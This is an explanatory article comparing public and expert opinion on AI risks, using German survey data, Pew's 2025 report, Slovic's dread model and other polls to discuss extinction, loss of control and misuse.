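Compared with experts, the public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity, escape control or become conscious. Experts thought it much more likely that AI would favour some groups over others, and somewhat more likely that criminals would misuse it. The two groups' likelihood estimates differed most on whether AI would be funny.

Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. A gap of ten or fifteen points on a single statement could easily be due to chance, but the 56-point gap on the statement about destroying humanity could not.

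Part of that gap may come from careless answers. The public's average scores were closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' were, and carelessness would have this effect because random answers average out near zero. The public gave the end of humanity an overall value of −43, while the experts gave it −81. It seems unlikely that ordinary Germans mind human extinction only about half as much as experts do. If inattention halved that score, it could also have moved the public's estimate of extinction from very unlikely to slightly unlikely.

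The public leaned towards thinking that people would lose control of AI, while experts leaned towards thinking they would not. Inattention can't explain this difference, because random answers don't push an average past zero. The researchers had also removed 254 people who failed an attention check, rushed or left the survey unfinished. The difference is therefore probably real, though the study predates the incidents of 2026, and experts might now answer less confidently.

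### Hope for themselves, distrust of everyone else

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has larger samples. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, weighted to represent the population, and 1,013 experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered ethics and social science as well as engineering.

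| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a good effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a good effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
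| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

The public and experts disagree most about how much good AI will do, especially for them personally. They agree almost exactly about false information and bias, and a similarly small share of each group trusts companies. More than half of each group worry that regulation will be too weak rather than too strict.

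The public isn't gloomier than experts about every job. Most people in both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public. The public was more likely than experts to expect job losses for musicians, teachers and doctors.

### Dread

Psychologists have an established explanation for why the public and experts disagree about technology. Starting in the 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power, on their riskiness and other qualities. Slovic reported in "Perception of Risk" (1987) that most of these qualities came down to two factors. These were dread, which combines a lack of control with the potential to kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible or poorly understood. Ordinary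 people's ratings of risk followed dread closely and unfamiliarity less so, while experts' ratings followed the number of people a hazard killed each year. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

AI should be an ideal case for Slovic's account, because an uncontrollable machine that could kill everyone is new and scores extremely high on dread. The account therefore predicts that the public's concern will exceed experts' by the most on statements about extinction and loss of control.

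That is roughly what the German study found for likelihood, but Slovic was explaining ratings of risk, where the prediction fails. The public rated the risk of AI destroying humanity 12 points higher than experts did, and the risk of losing control 13 points higher. Both gaps are slightly smaller than the 15-point average across all 71 statements. The public's fear of pilotless aeroplanes, 50 points higher than that of experts, fits the idea of dread well. But the largest gap, 64 points, was over AI helping people to have better relationships, which few people would call a catastrophe. The next largest was over AI explaining its decisions.

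Pew's findings also fit poorly with the idea that people worry about AI because it is unfamiliar. The public worries far more than experts about job losses, and unemployment is a familiar problem. Worry caused by unfamiliarity should also fade as people use AI. By 2026 half of Americans used chatbots, yet most still thought AI was moving too fast, and Pew had already found concern growing between 2021 and 2024. But AI also became more capable in those years, so people may have been getting used to one system while hearing about a less familiar one.

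Another finding by Slovic and others fits the evidence better: people often judge a technology by their overall feeling about it. Those who like it tend to think it useful and safe, and those who dislike it tend to think it useless and dangerous, although useful things are often risky. A correlation of −1 between a person's ratings of risk and benefit would mean that the two always move in opposite directions, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. In the German study, the correlation was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for experts. The public seems to have judged AI more as a single thing that is either good or bad than experts did.

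The researchers also worked out how much risk ($R$) and benefit ($B$) each contributed to a person's overall view of AI ($V$):

$$V_{\text{public}}=-0.04-0.36R+0.70B$$

$$V_{\text{experts}}=-0.10-0.20R+0.62B$$

An extra point of risk lowered the public's overall view of AI almost twice as much as the experts'. Both groups gave more weight to benefit than to risk. This fits Pew's finding that the two groups disagree most about AI's benefits, since people who expect no benefit have no reason to accept even a small risk.

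Americans make exceptions for uses of AI whose benefits they can see. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19 percent for the economy and 5 percent for U.S.-China relations. Slovic found a similar exception for X-rays, which the League of Women Voters ranked as far less risky than nuclear power and experts ranked as riskier.

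Slovic's experts also had an advantage that AI experts lack. They could look up how many people die each year in cars or from smoking. There are no such figures for extinction by AI, so when experts and the public disagree about it, nobody can settle the matter by counting deaths. (And Slovic's experts numbered only 15.)

### Knowledge, money and trust

The database poll found that most people misunderstand how a chatbot works, which gives some support to the idea that the public may be more afraid than experts because it knows less. But a wrong mental model isn't necessarily a frightening one, and thinking of a chatbot as a database should make a takeover seem less likely.

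The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans who scored well on its questions about AI were readier to acknowledge the risks and wanted stricter regulation than those who scored badly. People who claimed experience, because they used AI a lot, called themselves experts or worked in technology, answered much like people with low scores. The result needs some caution because a campaign group decided what counted as knowledge. But in Field's survey of experts, those who knew the vocabulary of alignment were also more worried. Better-informed people were not calmer in either survey, which is evidence against ignorance as the explanation for the public's fear.

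Experts' stake in AI explains more of the difference. People who publish on AI work in a field with money and prestige, and three-quarters of Pew's experts expected to benefit personally. Members of the public were more likely to expect harm than benefit, and some expect AI to raise their household bills. Only 14 percent of Americans in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey thought AI would have a good effect on household utility costs. Self-interest would account for the large gaps over jobs and personal benefit, and for the small ones over bias and false information, which also threaten experts. It doesn't easily explain why the German public is more inclined than experts to expect a conscious machine.

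Distrust of companies can't explain much of the gap between the public and experts, because experts share it. In Pew's 2024 surveys, the two groups' levels of distrust differed by four points. In 2026 the public's figure was still 59 percent, and its distrust of government regulation had risen to 67 percent. Trust differs more among experts, depending on where they work. Of those at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39 percent of those who worked for one. That difference could reflect self-interest, better information about what companies do, or a tendency for people who distrust companies not to join them.

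Gender divides the experts more than it divides the public. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, but only 36 percent of the female experts did. Among the public, the figures were 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women. Knowing about AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same view of it. The experts' overall figure of 56 percent implies that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, so the mix of men and women accounts for only 6 or 7 points of the 39-point gap with the public.

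### Who counts as an expert

Whether experts worry less than the public depends on whom researchers count as experts. Pew Research Center chose people who speak and publish at AI conferences. The German researchers started with their own academic contacts and recent authors, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of their 119 experts, 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI, and half had five years' experience or less.

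Other surveys choose experts who work on the dangers of AI. All but three of the 272 people on the MIT panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of those who named an employer, 45 percent worked at a university and 4 percent at a leading AI company.

People who choose careers in AI risk probably already found AI worrying, and people who build AI probably already found it promising, so neither group is a neutral sample of people who understand AI. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were much less likely than the other academics to think that people overstate catastrophic risk. Depending on which experts it samples, a survey could find them calmer or more alarmed than the public.

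The public varies too. The Harvard audience, for example, was already very worried before the talk began.

### How much danger, and which

On average, the public seems to see more danger than experts do, and the German statements suggest that the two groups also expect different dangers. The public's likelihood scores exceeded the experts' most on statements in which AI itself destroys humanity, escapes control or regards people as enemies. Experts gave higher scores than the public to several harms in which AI serves someone's purposes. They thought it more likely that criminals would misuse AI, that an elite would influence it (52 against the public's 28) and that it would supervise people's behaviour in public (71 against 55). They also rated the personal risk of all three higher than the public did.

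The public and the experts seem to disagree about threat models, with the public closer to Skynet and the experts closer to an ordinary tool, but the division isn't clean. Experts were more inclined than the public to expect AI to make independent decisions that affect people's lives (57 to 34) and to improve itself (58 to 45). They seem to expect autonomy without the hostility or consciousness that films add. Alignment researchers describe the problem the same way, though most of these experts evidently did not expect it to end in extinction.

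The public may be picturing film scenarios less often than its answers suggest. Someone who thinks people will lose control of AI could be imagining a robot uprising, or a bank that can't explain why its software refused a loan. The phrase "destroys humanity" also covers an AI that acts on its own, one that follows a dictator's orders and one that helps a terrorist make a virus. Experts who expect misuse and members of the public who expect a rebellion could therefore give that statement the same score.

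Neither the German study nor Pew's main findings compare how the public and experts think a catastrophe would unfold, how long it would take or what could stop it. Pew's main findings barely mention catastrophe. The German study covers it, but respondents judged only whether each outcome will occur within ten years and how they feel about it, so someone who expects extinction in 2050 would have to answer that it won't happen.

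The surveys of images don't compare the public with experts either. Cheng and colleagues asked the public for metaphors without asking a matching group of experts, and Field asked only experts whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Field's results shouldn't be compared with the 10 percent of Americans whose metaphor for AI was a tool, because the experts were predicting what AI will become, while the Americans were describing the AI they already had.
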